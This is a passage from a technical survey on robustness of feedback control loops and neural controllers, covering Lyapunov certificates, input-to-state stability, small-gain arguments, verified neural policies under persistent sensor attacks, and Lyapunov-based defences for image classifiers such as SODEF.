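The controller plans two steps ahead and must end exactly at the equilibrium. If a is not zero, the only plan that does this is u = 1, which leads to (0, r), followed by u = 0, which leads to (0, 0). If a is zero, the optimal plan is u = 0, which reaches the equilibrium in one step. Every trajectory therefore reaches the equilibrium within two steps.

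Now let the state be (0, 1), and let an attacker change the measured value of a from 0 to 0.000001. The controller chooses u = 1, and the plant stays at (0, 1). If the attacker repeats this at every step, the state never gets closer to the equilibrium. Any nonzero error has the same effect, so making the sensor more accurate does not help. A disturbance on the plant that adds a small constant δ to both variables at every step is even worse, because a is never zero when the controller measures it, and b grows without limit by at least δ per step.

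The nominal loop nevertheless has a Lyapunov function V, equal to r when a is zero and 2r otherwise. The first step at least halves V and the second brings it to zero. But V jumps when a becomes nonzero, and no continuous function could replace it. From a state (a, 1) with a tiny nonzero a, the loop moves to a state very close to (0, 1). A continuous V would have almost the same value at both states, so it could not fall by a definite amount as the Lyapunov condition requires.

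The policy also jumps, from u = 0 to u = 1, so its certified radius at (0, 1) is zero. An evaluator who tested the policy's robustness at that point would find the problem immediately, even though the stability proof is correct.

Standard designs can have the same defect. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives examples, as does a later journal paper, *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004). The failures occur when the plan must keep the state out of forbidden areas or bring it to a target within a short planning horizon. Arbitrarily small disturbances can then hold the state far from its target. The state stays well inside the region where the planner can find a valid plan, so the controller never reports a fault. Linear plants with convex constraints do not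 have this problem.

A robot that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right needs a boundary at which its choice switches. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that the measurement noise the robot's control loop can tolerate shrinks to zero as the controller samples faster. Suppose the robot moves sideways at 1 metre per second. If it measures its position every 0.1 seconds, it is 10 centimetres past the boundary at the next measurement, and only an error larger than that can reverse its choice. If it measures every 0.01 seconds, an error of just over 1 centimetre is enough, and an attacker who introduces such errors can keep the robot hesitating in front of the obstacle.

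This kind of failure requires a jump in the policy, but a jump does not always cause it. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) analyses a plant that only a discontinuous policy can stabilise, in which the action u adds u to one state variable and u³ to the other. The optimal cost jumps along a curve through the equilibrium, but the loop still tolerates small disturbances. After one action, the state lies in a region that does not touch the curve, and the gap between them widens with distance from the equilibrium. A disturbance can push the state across the curve close to the equilibrium, but the jump there is tiny.

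Engineers can also choose a design that avoids the problem. In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) replace hard limits on the state with penalties and let the plan end anywhere in a region around the target where a simple backup controller works. They prove that this design tolerates disturbances and measurement errors up to some positive size, even if the planner does not find the best plan. In a 2025 lecture, *Nonlinear model predictive control*, Rawlings stresses that the result does not require either the policy or the optimal cost to be continuous.

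### What continuity guarantees

Most loops are continuous, and a nominally stable continuous loop tolerates small disturbances. Sontag, in *A Remark on the Converging-Input Converging-State Property*, proves this for continuous-time systems whose equations satisfy a local Lipschitz condition. For any closed and bounded set of starting states inside the region of attraction, and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that, if the disturbance always stays below δ, every trajectory from the set comes within ε of the equilibrium and remains there.

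The proof compares the disturbed trajectory with the undisturbed one over a finite time. After some time T, every undisturbed trajectory that starts in the set is close to the equilibrium. A small enough disturbance can move a trajectory only slightly in that time, so the disturbed trajectory is also close to the equilibrium at time T. Repeating the argument from there, again with a small enough disturbance, covers the next stretch of length T, and so on.

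Messina, Tuna and Teel give a matching result for digital controllers in *Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback*. They assume that the plant's equations are continuous and the policy's output stays bounded on bounded sets, but the policy may be discontinuous. The loop then tolerates small disturbances and measurement errors exactly when it has a continuous Lyapunov function. The neural Lyapunov functions of Yang and colleagues are continuous, so a loop certified with one has some tolerance to these disturbances and errors.

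None of the counterexamples contradicts these theorems. Teel's predictive controller has no continuous Lyapunov function. Teel and Hespanha's loop has one, but its dangerous starting states move off to infinity as the disturbance shrinks, while the theorems fix a bounded set of starting states before bounding the disturbance. With h(s) = 2 min(|s|, 1) and a start within distance 1 of the equilibrium, a still shrinks to zero under any disturbance below 0.25. The loop with the motor limit tolerates only disturbances below 0.02 from a start at 4.9, and only those below 0.002 from a start at 4.99.

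The theorems guarantee that a suitable δ exists but don't give its value, which limits their use against an adversary of a given size. Suppose the state of the one-number loop must stay within 0.1 of zero. With k = 1.2, the loop tolerates measurement errors of up to 0.083. With k = 2.15 the limit is 0.0023, and with k = 2.199 it is 0.000045, which may be less than the sensor's rounding error. The theorems apply to all three loops, since each is continuous and asymptotically stable. A network built from standard layers is also continuous, so the theorems cover practically every neural policy, including very fragile ones.

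An evaluator judging a particular attack needs a number, such as a disturbance gain or, more generally, the explicit constants in a proof of input-to-state stability. Control engineers have also long used two other numbers, which measure how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable.

### Gain and phase margins

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's feedback can grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable. A motor stronger than its model, or a sensor that reads 5 per cent too high, scales the feedback in this way. The one-number loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2, so a loop with k = 2.15 becomes unstable if the feedback is 3 per cent stronger than planned.

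The phase margin is the extra lag that a feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Feedback opposes a deviation, but if the deviation oscillates and the correction arrives late enough, the correction pushes in the same direction as the swing. The margin is measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle, at the frequency where an oscillation returns from one trip around the loop at its original size.

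With k = 1.2, that oscillation has a period of about 5.5 steps, so a one-step delay adds a lag of 65 degrees. This exceeds the phase margin of 49 degrees, which is why the policy u = −1.2x fails when its measurements arrive one step late. With k = 0.25, the period is 46 steps, so a one-step delay adds a lag of only 8 degrees, and the loop remains stable even with a delay of four steps.

| Gain k | Share of V left after one step | Disturbance gain | Stable if feedback changes by a factor between | Phase margin |
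|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90.25% | 5 | 0.80 and 8.80 | 33° |
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.2 | 0.17 and 1.83 | 49° |
| 2.15 | 90.25% | 43 | 0.09 and 1.02 | 11° |

The margins clearly separate the loop with k = 2.15 from the one with k = 0.25, although V decreases at the same rate in both. But the margins do not replace the disturbance gain. The loop with k = 0.25 tolerates a far larger increase in feedback gain and longer delays than the loop with k = 1.2, but false measurements can push it about four times as far from the equilibrium as they push the k = 1.2 loop.

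The gain and phase margins also each cover only one kind of change. The loop with k = 1.2 tolerates feedback that is 1.5 times too strong or 40 degrees of extra lag, but not both together, because the stronger feedback reduces its phase margin to 32 degrees. A disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) extends this measure to neural policies. Under its definition, a policy satisfies a disk margin of size α if it stabilises every plant whose unmodelled behaviour at the input has a gain below α.

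### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

By the 1970s, engineers had good reason to expect adequate margins from optimal control. A linear-quadratic regulator is the policy that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions for a linear plant. If it receives the exact state, it remains stable when its feedback doubles or halves, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) notes that these guarantees hold under some technical assumptions.

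A controller usually receives a few noisy measurements instead of the exact state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator handles this by estimating the state with a Kalman filter, which is the optimal estimator for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. The resulting loop is asymptotically stable and optimal for the model. Whether it also has guaranteed margins was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it does not.

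Doyle's counterexample is an unstable plant with two state variables, one noisy measurement and one action. The designer chooses a weight q, which penalises deviations relative to actions, and a value σ for the strength of the random disturbances. Suppose the real motor is m times as strong as the model assumes. Doyle computed the loop's characteristic polynomial and showed that the loop can be stable only if

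1 − (f + d − 4)/(2fd) < m < 1 + 1/(fd),

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Since f and d are always above 4, the loop becomes unstable if the motor is 6.25 per cent stronger than the model, whatever the designer chooses. If q and σ are both 10,000, then f and d are about 102, and the loop becomes unstable if the motor is 0.01 per cent stronger or 1 per cent weaker. Larger values shrink the margins further, towards zero.

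Doyle points out that designers often raised these two values on purpose because they believed this made the loop less sensitive. He adds that margins can vanish for stable plants too.

This result is also consistent with the continuity theorems. Each of Doyle's loops is linear and stable, so a bounded disturbance causes a deviation at most proportional to its size, and each loop has some positive gain margin. But no single positive margin holds for every design, so an engineer cannot infer a minimum margin just from knowing that the regulator is optimal and the loop is stable. Doyle concludes that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design.

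## Proving stability under bounded disturbances

Several guarantees are stronger than a nominal Lyapunov proof because they account for disturbances. They differ in which disturbances they cover and what they establish about the state.

### Input-to-state stability

Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, calls a system input-to-state stable if every starting state and every disturbance d satisfy

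|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖),

where ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. The function β grows with the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with its size. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, and the state ends up within about γ(‖d‖) of the equilibrium.

For the one-number loop without a motor limit, with measurement errors of up to e, the bound is

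|x(t)| ≤ |1.2 − k|^t |x(0)| + k e / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

The last term is the disturbance gain times e. The loop is therefore input-to-state stable for every k between 0.2 and 2.2, including fragile choices such as k = 2.15. As Sontag explains, researchers using this theory usually ask whether suitable functions β and γ exist, not what their values are.

Every asymptotically stable linear system is input-to-state stable, but a nonlinear one may not be. In one of Sontag's examples, the state x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + d, where d is the disturbance. Without a disturbance, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the arctangent is always less than π/2, so a constant disturbance of 2 pushes the state upward forever at a rate of more than 0.42. Similarly, a robot arm with a standard tracking controller settles at any fixed target, but some bounded, moving targets excite a resonance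 that makes its motion grow without limit.

Both examples have a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, which bounds the state by the accumulated disturbance instead of its peak. This bound limits how far a brief attack can push the state, but it provides no such limit for an attack that never stops.

The matching Lyapunov condition in continuous time is

rate of change of V ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

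where α and σ are zero at zero and increase without limit. A system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a smooth function V of this kind. For the one-number loop, which moves in steps, V(x) = |x| satisfies a similar condition:

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −(1 − |1.2 − k|) |x(t)| + k |n(t)|.

With k = 2.15, the right-hand side is −0.05|x| + 2.15|n|, so V is guaranteed to decrease only while the state is more than 43 times as large as the error.

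Input-to-state stability also lets us prove a system stable by analyzing its parts separately. If one input-to-state stable system feeds another, the pair is input-to-state stable too. Teel and Hespanha's example showed that a good policy and a good observer can fail when combined. This cannot happen if the controlled plant is input-to-state stable with the estimation error as its disturbance, and the estimation error decays to zero whatever the plant does.

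### The small-gain theorem

The plant and the policy form a feedback loop, so each one's output acts as a disturbance on the other. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if signals shrink each time they go around it. When the gains are constants, this condition requires their product to be below 1.

Take a plant that is stable without control:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t).

The effect of each action halves at every step. If no action is larger than U, their combined effect is at most U × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2U, so the gain from action to state is 2. A policy with u(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant L has gain at most L. The product of the two gains is at most 2L, so the loop is stable for every such policy with L below 0.5.

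The same argument limits the damage from false measurements. If the errors are at most e, the largest lasting deviation X satisfies

X ≤ 2L (X + e), and hence X ≤ 2L e / (1 − 2L).

For L = 0.4, the deviation is at most 4e.

The proof uses only one number from the policy, a bound that a Lipschitz certificate provides. An engineer can retrain the network without redoing the proof, provided the new network satisfies the same bound. The loop also stays stable if measurements arrive late, because a delay does not change the largest value of a signal.

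However, the theorem does not account for the direction in which the policy pushes the state, so it does not cover many policies that stabilise the plant. With u = −1.4x, each step multiplies the state by −0.9, so the loop is stable, although the policy's Lipschitz constant is almost three times the limit. Linear policies u = −kx stabilise this plant for k between −0.5 and 1.5, but the theorem covers only k between −0.5 and 0.5.

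If a policy has memory, one measurement can affect many later actions, so the gain has to compare entire sequences. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) describes networks with memory that have a built-in bound on this gain. Whatever weights training produces, the effect of the network's starting state decays exponentially, and the network's gain stays below a value the designer chose beforehand. This gain compares the total squared size of the output and input sequences, so the plant's gain has to use the same measure.

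For an unstable plant the argument cannot start. On x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), a constant action of 0.01 drives the state to infinity, so the plant's gain is infinite. The remedy is to split off a linear part of the policy that stabilises the plant. If u = −x + r(x), the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.2 x(t) + r(x(t)).

The gain from r to the state is now 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so the loop is stable if r(0) = 0 and the Lipschitz constant of r is below 0.8.

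The motor limit shows how the small-gain argument works on a limited region. If the policy is −x, cut off at −1 and 1, the residual r is zero for states between −1 and 1, and x − 1 for states above 1. Its slope there is 1, so the global argument fails. This is the correct result, because the loop diverges when it starts at 6. But for states beyond 1 in magnitude, the ratio of |r(x)| to |x| is 1 − 1/|x|, which is below 0.8 as long as the state is between −5 and 5. The small-gain argument recovers the whole region of attraction in this case.

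### Robust invariance

A set is robustly invariant if no permitted disturbance can push a trajectory out of it. With k = 1.2, the motor limit, and a wind of up to 0.05 in either direction, the interval from −4.75 to 4.75 is robustly invariant. At its upper edge, the strongest wind moves the state to 1.2 × 4.75 − 1 + 0.05 = 4.75. If every dangerous state lies outside the interval, the loop is safe whenever it starts inside.

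A state can stay in an invariant set without approaching the equilibrium. For example, a steady wind can hold it at 4.75 forever. To prove that the state gets close to the equilibrium, we need a Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere in the set except near the equilibrium. Here V(x) = x² decreases whenever |x| is between 0.05 and 4.75. The state can't converge to zero while the wind blows, but any trajectory that starts with |x| < 4.75 ends up within 0.05 of zero, or arbitrarily close to that range. This property is called ultimate boundedness.

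### Dissipativity and quadratic constraints

Dissipativity allows V to rise, but only by as much as the disturbance supplies. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, write the condition as

V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ the sum of s(d(t), e(t)) from t = 0 to K − 1.

Here d is the disturbance, e is an output that should stay small, and V, now called the storage function, only has to be zero at the equilibrium and never negative. The function s is the supply rate, and the choice of s determines the guarantee. If s = 0, V never increases, and if s = g²‖d‖² − ‖e‖², the total squared output is at most V(x(0)) plus g² times the total squared disturbance.

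In the one-number loop with k = 1.2, x(t+1) = −1.2 n(t), so V(x) = x² changes by exactly 1.44 n(t)² − x(t)² at each step. This change equals the supply rate above with g = 1.2.

A bound on total deviation limits the peak deviation only loosely. If the loop starts at zero and an attacker applies errors of size e for 100 steps, the inequality alone allows a single deviation as large as 10 × 1.2e = 12e. No deviation in this loop exceeds 1.2e, but proving that requires an invariant set or an input-to-state bound.

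Quadratic constraints describe components that the engineer does not know exactly. Suppose an unknown component turns a signal v into w, and the only known fact is that

α² v² − w² ≥ 0,

which means that w is at most α times as large as v. If v is the commanded action, w is the error in the delivered action, and α is 0.25, the constraint covers a motor that is up to 25 per cent too strong or too weak, even if the error changes at every step. The one-number loop with k = 1.2 then shrinks the state to at most 0.3 times its size per step. With k = 2.15 the state can grow by a factor of 1.49, which fits that loop's gain margin of 2 per cent.

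| Guarantee | Perturbation it allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Input-to-state stability | Any disturbance with a finite peak | The effect of the start fades, and the peak limits the remaining deviation |
| Small-gain theorem | Any policy or other component with a small enough gain | The loop is stable, with an explicit bound on the deviation |
| Robust invariance | Any sequence of disturbances within a fixed limit | The state never leaves the set |
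| Dissipativity with quadratic constraints | Disturbances, plus unknown components that obey a stated inequality | Depends on the supply rate, such as a bound on the total squared output |

The choice of method depends on the claim. An invariant set is enough to prove that "the robot never touches the wall", without proving convergence. An input-to-state bound suits a designer who has yet to choose a sensor, since it bounds the deviation for every level of sensor error. The small-gain theorem is convenient when the policy will change often. If the main worry is an inaccurate plant model, quadratic constraints can represent the inaccuracy directly.

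### From a network certificate to a loop guarantee

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) gives the clearest example of turning a network certificate into a guarantee about a control loop. The adversary may alter the measurements and disturb the plant at every step, indefinitely, as long as each change stays within a fixed bound. The plant is linear, apart from a block of bounded model error, and starts at zero. The aim is to keep the state, measurements and actions within given limits.

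The proof requires a set of limits that satisfies three conditions:

1. **Network certificate.** For every measurement within its limit, the network's action is within its limit.
2. **Model error.** As long as the signals that feed the model error stay within their limit, the error stays within its own.
3. **Feedback.** Attacks, actions and model errors within their limits can never combine to push a measurement, or a signal that feeds the model error, beyond its limit.

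A verifier built for image classifiers can establish the first condition, since it bounds a network's outputs over a box of inputs. The third condition comes from the plant's equations. The calculation adds up the absolute values of each past input's remaining effect on the present measurement, which assumes that every past input had the worst possible sign.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The first measurement is within its limit, so the first action is too. If all signals have stayed within their limits so far, the third condition keeps the next measurement within its limit, and the network certificate then guarantees the same for the next action. The limits therefore define a robustly invariant set.

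On the plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), with measurement errors of up to 0.1 and no model error, the feedback condition becomes

0.1 + 2 × (limit on the action) ≤ limit on the measurement.

Suppose the policy multiplies its measurement by 3 and clips the result to between −1 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 3, six times what the small-gain theorem allows. But its actions never exceed 1, so a measurement limit of 2.1 satisfies all the conditions, and the state never exceeds 2.

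This loop is not stable, because near zero each step without an attack multiplies the state by 3.5. Wang and colleagues say that their theorem certifies boundedness and not stability. They argue that a persistent attack leaves "no significant difference" between the two, since even a stable loop then has a lasting deviation. That is reasonable only while the attack continues. Once the errors stop, a stable loop returns to zero, whereas this one settles at 2 or −2.

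Wang and colleagues also prove that their conditions can be met whenever the Lipschitz version of the small-gain argument succeeds. The conditions can even certify a policy that jumps between a few fixed actions, and so has no Lipschitz constant, because the verifier needs only the size of the largest action.

To find the limits, the algorithm starts with a measurement limit of zero, bounds the network's actions, and computes the largest measurement that could result. It raises the limit to that value and repeats. The search succeeds when the limit stops growing and fails if a signal exceeds what the user allows. For an unstable plant, the algorithm first splits a linear part off the network, using either the network's slope at zero or the average of the verifier's upper and lower linear bounds.

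The method was tested on a cart-pole, using a small network with 16 units in each hidden layer. Many of the trained policies earned a perfect reward but became unstable in longer simulations, so the reward was changed to penalise deviations and effort. The attacker could alter only the measured angle of the pole.

The Lipschitz method certified the controller against attacks of up to 0.014 degrees. Allowing the pole a larger deviation did not help, because the method's conditions fail for any stronger attack. With an allowed deviation of 0.7 degrees, the new method certified the controller against attacks 5.3 times as large, or about 0.074 degrees. If anything, the comparison favours the Lipschitz method, because its Lipschitz constant was estimated by sampling and may have been too low. Both figures are for a linearised cart-pole, so they do not cover large angles.

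In a further test, Wang and colleagues treated the plant's equations as unknown. They fitted a linear model to simulated episodes of 30 steps each and estimated its error by resampling the data. With 100 episodes, they could certify almost as much as with the true linear model. The guarantee depends on the estimated error bound, which probably holds but is not certain.

### An attack in time with the loop

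Wang and colleagues also designed an attack and compared it with random measurement errors. For each of 2,500 steps, they calculated whether a positive error would raise or lower the pole's final angle, then chose the sign that would raise it. The calculation leaves out the nonlinear part of the policy, so a stronger attack may exist.

Sizes are given in units of 0.014 degrees. With errors of up to 5 units, the attack pushed the pole 31.4 units from upright, or about 0.44 degrees. Random errors with the same limit never moved it more than 5.2 units in a million steps, and the standard deviation was 1.1. An attacker can cause six times that maximum in 50 seconds, so a one-in-a-million estimate based on random tests would not hold under attack. The certified bound is fairly close to the deviation the attack caused. It guarantees a deviation of at most 50 units for errors of up to 5.3, so the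 true worst case for errors of 5 lies between 31.4 and 50.

The gap comes from resonance. After a push, a lightly damped loop oscillates at its own frequency. Even tiny pushes make each swing larger than the last if they are timed to match that frequency, whereas random pushes mostly cancel.

When k = 0.9, the loop for the one-number plant with a one-step delay is stable, but after a push the state oscillates with a period of about seven steps, and the swings shrink by only 5 per cent per step. A constant measurement error of e shifts the state by 1.3e. Random errors of +e or −e typically move it by about 2.7e. If an attacker instead flips the sign of the error every three or four steps, in time with the oscillation, the deviation approaches 15e.

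Good timing helps the attacker more when the loop has a longer memory, because the attacker can make more past errors add up. Longer random tests hardly help, because random signs almost never match the whole pattern.

### Certificates trained against disturbances

Wang and colleagues check a finished policy, while other methods train the policy and its certificate together against an adversary. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues train a second network to choose harmful changes to the plant, such as a heavier pole or different gravity. They alternate between improving this adversary and improving the policy and its Lyapunov function, and add states that violate the Lyapunov conditions to the training data. But this tests the conditions only against the changes that one trained adversary makes.

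Junnarkar and colleagues extend the level-set approach of Yang and colleagues to prove stability under every permitted disturbance and every permitted signal from the unknown component. From any state in the level set, and for any such disturbance and signal, the next state must lie in the level set and V must satisfy the dissipation inequality. Training removes violations that PGD finds by searching over states, disturbances and unknown signals together. The box grows during training, as in the two-stage method, and alpha-beta-CROWN checks the final result.

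The proof improves on older methods mainly by bounding the known parts of the loop directly. The usual alternative is to replace every nonlinear part with quadratic constraints, which yields a linear matrix inequality that a convex solver can handle in seconds but discards a lot of information. For angles x between −π and π, for example, such a constraint may only require sin(x) to lie between 0 and x. At 3 radians, it allows any value from 0 to 3, although the sine is 0.14. Junnarkar and colleagues use quadratic constraints only for the unknown component, and the verifier bounds the sine, the motor limit and the network directly.

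They tested the method on a pendulum whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. In one experiment, a disturbance of up to 10 per cent of the motor's limit acts on the pendulum. In the other, the delivered action may differ from the commanded one by up to 25 per cent. The table gives the total computing time and the area of the certified region, with the angle in radians and the speed in radians per second.

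| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with motor error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Verifier, before training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Train the storage function only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Train the policy as well | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The largest region is 78 times the size of the baseline, or about nine times as wide in each direction. Most of that improvement comes from the verifier, which alone gives a factor of 51 with the original policy and storage function. Adversarial training adds another factor of 1.5. With motor error, the total improvement is a factor of 10. The verified region is close to the limit for this policy and storage function, because PGD found violations once the area exceeded about 13.1.

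The policy has two internal state variables, and the areas in the table include a pendulum state if the certificate holds for at least one setting of them. The guarantee may not hold for that pendulum state if the policy starts with a different internal state.

The disturbance experiment also certifies only a loose gain bound of 100. Under a constant disturbance at the limit of 0.075 newton metres, this bound allows a root-mean-square state of 7.5, which is more than a full turn if it is all in the angle. The invariant set is more useful than the gain bound. In the motor experiment, the supply rate is zero, which proves that V never rises but not that the state converges. The verifier also does not check a small ball around the equilibrium.

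*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* aims for ultimate boundedness instead. V must decrease under the worst permitted disturbance everywhere in the region except a small ball around the equilibrium. For a pendulum with an oscillating torque and unmodelled friction, the ball has a radius of 0.3. The verified invariant region covers 72 to 75 per cent of the state space, compared with 23 per cent for a linear-quadratic regulator and 29 per cent for an earlier neural method.

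The Lipschitz bound in this method mainly speeds up the proof. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of every layer also limits the second and third derivatives of V, so the verifier can approximate V on each box by a polynomial with a known error. Halving the box's width can shrink that error eightfold, whereas it only halves the error of a bound that uses just the Lipschitz constant, so the verifier needs fewer boxes.

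Even so, verification time rises steeply with dimension. Checking that V decreases took 0.7 seconds for the pendulum, which has two state variables, 13 seconds for a cart-pole with four, 8.4 minutes for a planar quadrotor with six, and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. Those times are for a two-layer V; a four-layer V took 78 seconds on the cart-pole. Halving the Lipschitz bound on V reduced the robot arm's time to 5.1 hours, but the paper includes a warning against reducing the bound much further. A flatter V is harder to train, and if the verifier's tolerance stays the same, some of the apparent speed-up comes from lower relative precision.

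### Shields that allow for model error

A shield corrects the network's actions at run time, so the network itself does not need to be verified. At each step, the shield checks whether the proposed action would make a known Lyapunov function decrease fast enough. If not, it substitutes the nearest action that would.

Suppose each step must reduce the state of the one-number plant to at most 90 per cent of its size. At x = 2, the network outputs u = −0.2, which would move the state to 2.2. The shield changes the action to −0.6, which gives 1.8. If the plant model may be wrong by up to 0.1 per step, the shield has to use −0.7 to keep the next state at or below 1.8.

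*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick et al., 2020) builds this correction into the network as its last layer. A convex solver first finds a linear controller and a Lyapunov function that decreases under every permitted disturbance. The linear controller's action is always acceptable, so the layer always has at least one action available. Training can then seek better average performance than the linear controller's while using only acceptable actions.

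*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) applies the idea to robot arms, using a learned Lyapunov function V and a partly learned plant model. If the model's error is at most δ and the slope of V is at most M, the error can change the rate at which V falls by at most Mδ. The shield therefore requires V to fall faster by that amount. The correction has a simple formula for robot arms, so the shield needs no solver at run time.

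A margin of fixed size can rule out every action near the equilibrium. In the one-number example, a state of 0.1 would have to shrink to 0.09, but the model error alone may contribute 0.1, so no action is acceptable. The theorem of Cirrincione and Fagiolini guarantees exponential convergence only if an acceptable action exists at every state. At the equilibrium the slope of V is zero, so no action can make V fall, and the condition fails for any nonzero δ. A shield with a fixed margin can at best bring the state close to the equilibrium. Donti and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the disturbance shrinks in proportion to the state and the action.

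Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that their margin depends on estimates. The proof requires the largest model error anywhere in the operating region, but training measures the average error. They estimate that the slope of V is at most about 600, so a model error of 0.01 requires a margin of 6. A strong disturbance could also push the arm out of the operating region, and the guarantee does not apply outside it.

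Checking the Lyapunov condition from samples also scales poorly with the number of state variables. Their bound on the largest violation has an error term that shrinks as N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of state variables. They count ten variables for a two-joint arm, including the tracking errors, so halving the error term takes about 4,000 (2¹²) times as many samples. A seven-joint arm has 35 variables by the same count, so halving the error term would take more than 100 billion times as many.

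## Using Lyapunov stability to defend a classifier

Training can shape all of a classifier's internal dynamics, and several groups have used it to make a network's internal state settle at an equilibrium. They hope an altered image will lead to the same equilibrium as the original, and so to the same label.

### A network that settles on a class

A residual network, a common type of image classifier, computes each layer's output by adding a correction to the layer's input. If the corrections become smaller and more numerous, the layers merge into a differential equation,

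dz/dt = f(z(t)).

This is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. An ordinary network, the feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. These form the starting state z(0). A numerical solver then solves the equation from z(0) up to a fixed integration time T, and a final layer predicts the label from z(T).

Suppose there is one feature and two classes, and the equation is dz/dt = z − z³. It has a stable equilibrium for each class, at −1 and 1, and an unstable one at 0. If the feature starts at 0.6, the state moves towards 1, and it still does if an attack lowers the feature to 0.3. But if the attack lowers it to −0.1, the state moves towards −1, and a narrow error becomes a confident one. A final layer that classifies by the sign of z(T) would give the same label if it used the sign of z(0), so stability adds no robustness in this example.

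Stability protects the label only under three conditions. Every permitted change to the image must leave the features in the region of attraction of the correct class. The stability condition must hold at the features of training, new and attacked images. The state must get close enough to the equilibrium by time T. In the example, a feature of 0.01 belongs to the class whose equilibrium is at 1, but the state reaches only 0.03 by T = 1 and does not pass 0.5 until about T = 4.

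### How SODEF places its equilibria

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduced a defence called SODEF, which adds three terms to the usual classification loss. One penalises the size of f at the training features, so that each feature lies near an equilibrium. The other two push the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, to be negative and larger in absolute value than the rest of their row combined. All eigenvalues of such a matrix have negative real parts, which makes an equilibrium asymptotically stable.

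The final layer assigns each class a fixed direction, and these directions are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, any two are about 96 degrees apart.

SODEF imposes its stability conditions only on average over the data. For example, if a slope is −3 at half the features and 1 at the other half, the average is −1. That looks stable, but nearby states move apart at the features where the slope is 1.

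Kang and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of features, some function f makes every feature in the set a stable equilibrium. They also prove that this is impossible when the features fill a continuous region, because f would have to be zero throughout it. Its slopes would then be zero too, and no point could attract its neighbours. They therefore prove a weaker main theorem, that under mild assumptions some function meets the averaged conditions and gives each class at least one stable equilibrium. The theorem does not show that training finds this function, or how large the regions of attraction are.

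The proof also shows that a function can satisfy every condition but hardly move an attacked feature back. The proof uses f(z) = −β(z − z*) around an equilibrium z* for each class, with β small enough to keep f small. If the features lie at a distance of 10 from z* and f may not exceed 0.1, then β can be at most 0.01. By T = 5, the state has covered only about 5 per cent of the distance to the equilibrium.

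The theorem does not limit how far a change to the image can move the features. Kang and colleagues say that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to derive, so they rely on experiments. In one, they perturbed the features directly with a single gradient step of size 0.5. SODEF kept 59.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 18.5 per cent for an ordinary neural ODE.

The layer-by-layer bound of Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff addresses this missing step because it starts at the image and needs no equilibrium. It limits how much each layer can amplify a perturbation, mainly through the size of the layer's weights.

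### SODEF under attack

On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues report 55.59 per cent accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by at most 0.1, compared with 3.21 per cent for an ordinary neural ODE. This attack is a crude search because its step size was also 0.1, so it could only leave each colour value unchanged or move it by the full 0.1 in either direction.

They also ran AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 and varied the integration time. The table shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, including results for two of AutoAttack's components.

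| Integration time T | No attack | PGD variant | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 3.52 | 73.95 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 95.00 | 12.59 | 80.62 | 4.52 |
| 7 | 94.92 | 73.05 | 81.30 | 24.22 |
| 8 | 95.10 | 92.41 | 80.86 | 80.16 |
| 10 | 95.02 | 92.67 | 85.55 | 82.81 |

Kang and colleagues interpret the jump as evidence that perturbations die out if the state has enough time to converge. But from T = 8 onwards, the gradient-based PGD variant does less damage than Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This is a standard sign of gradient masking.

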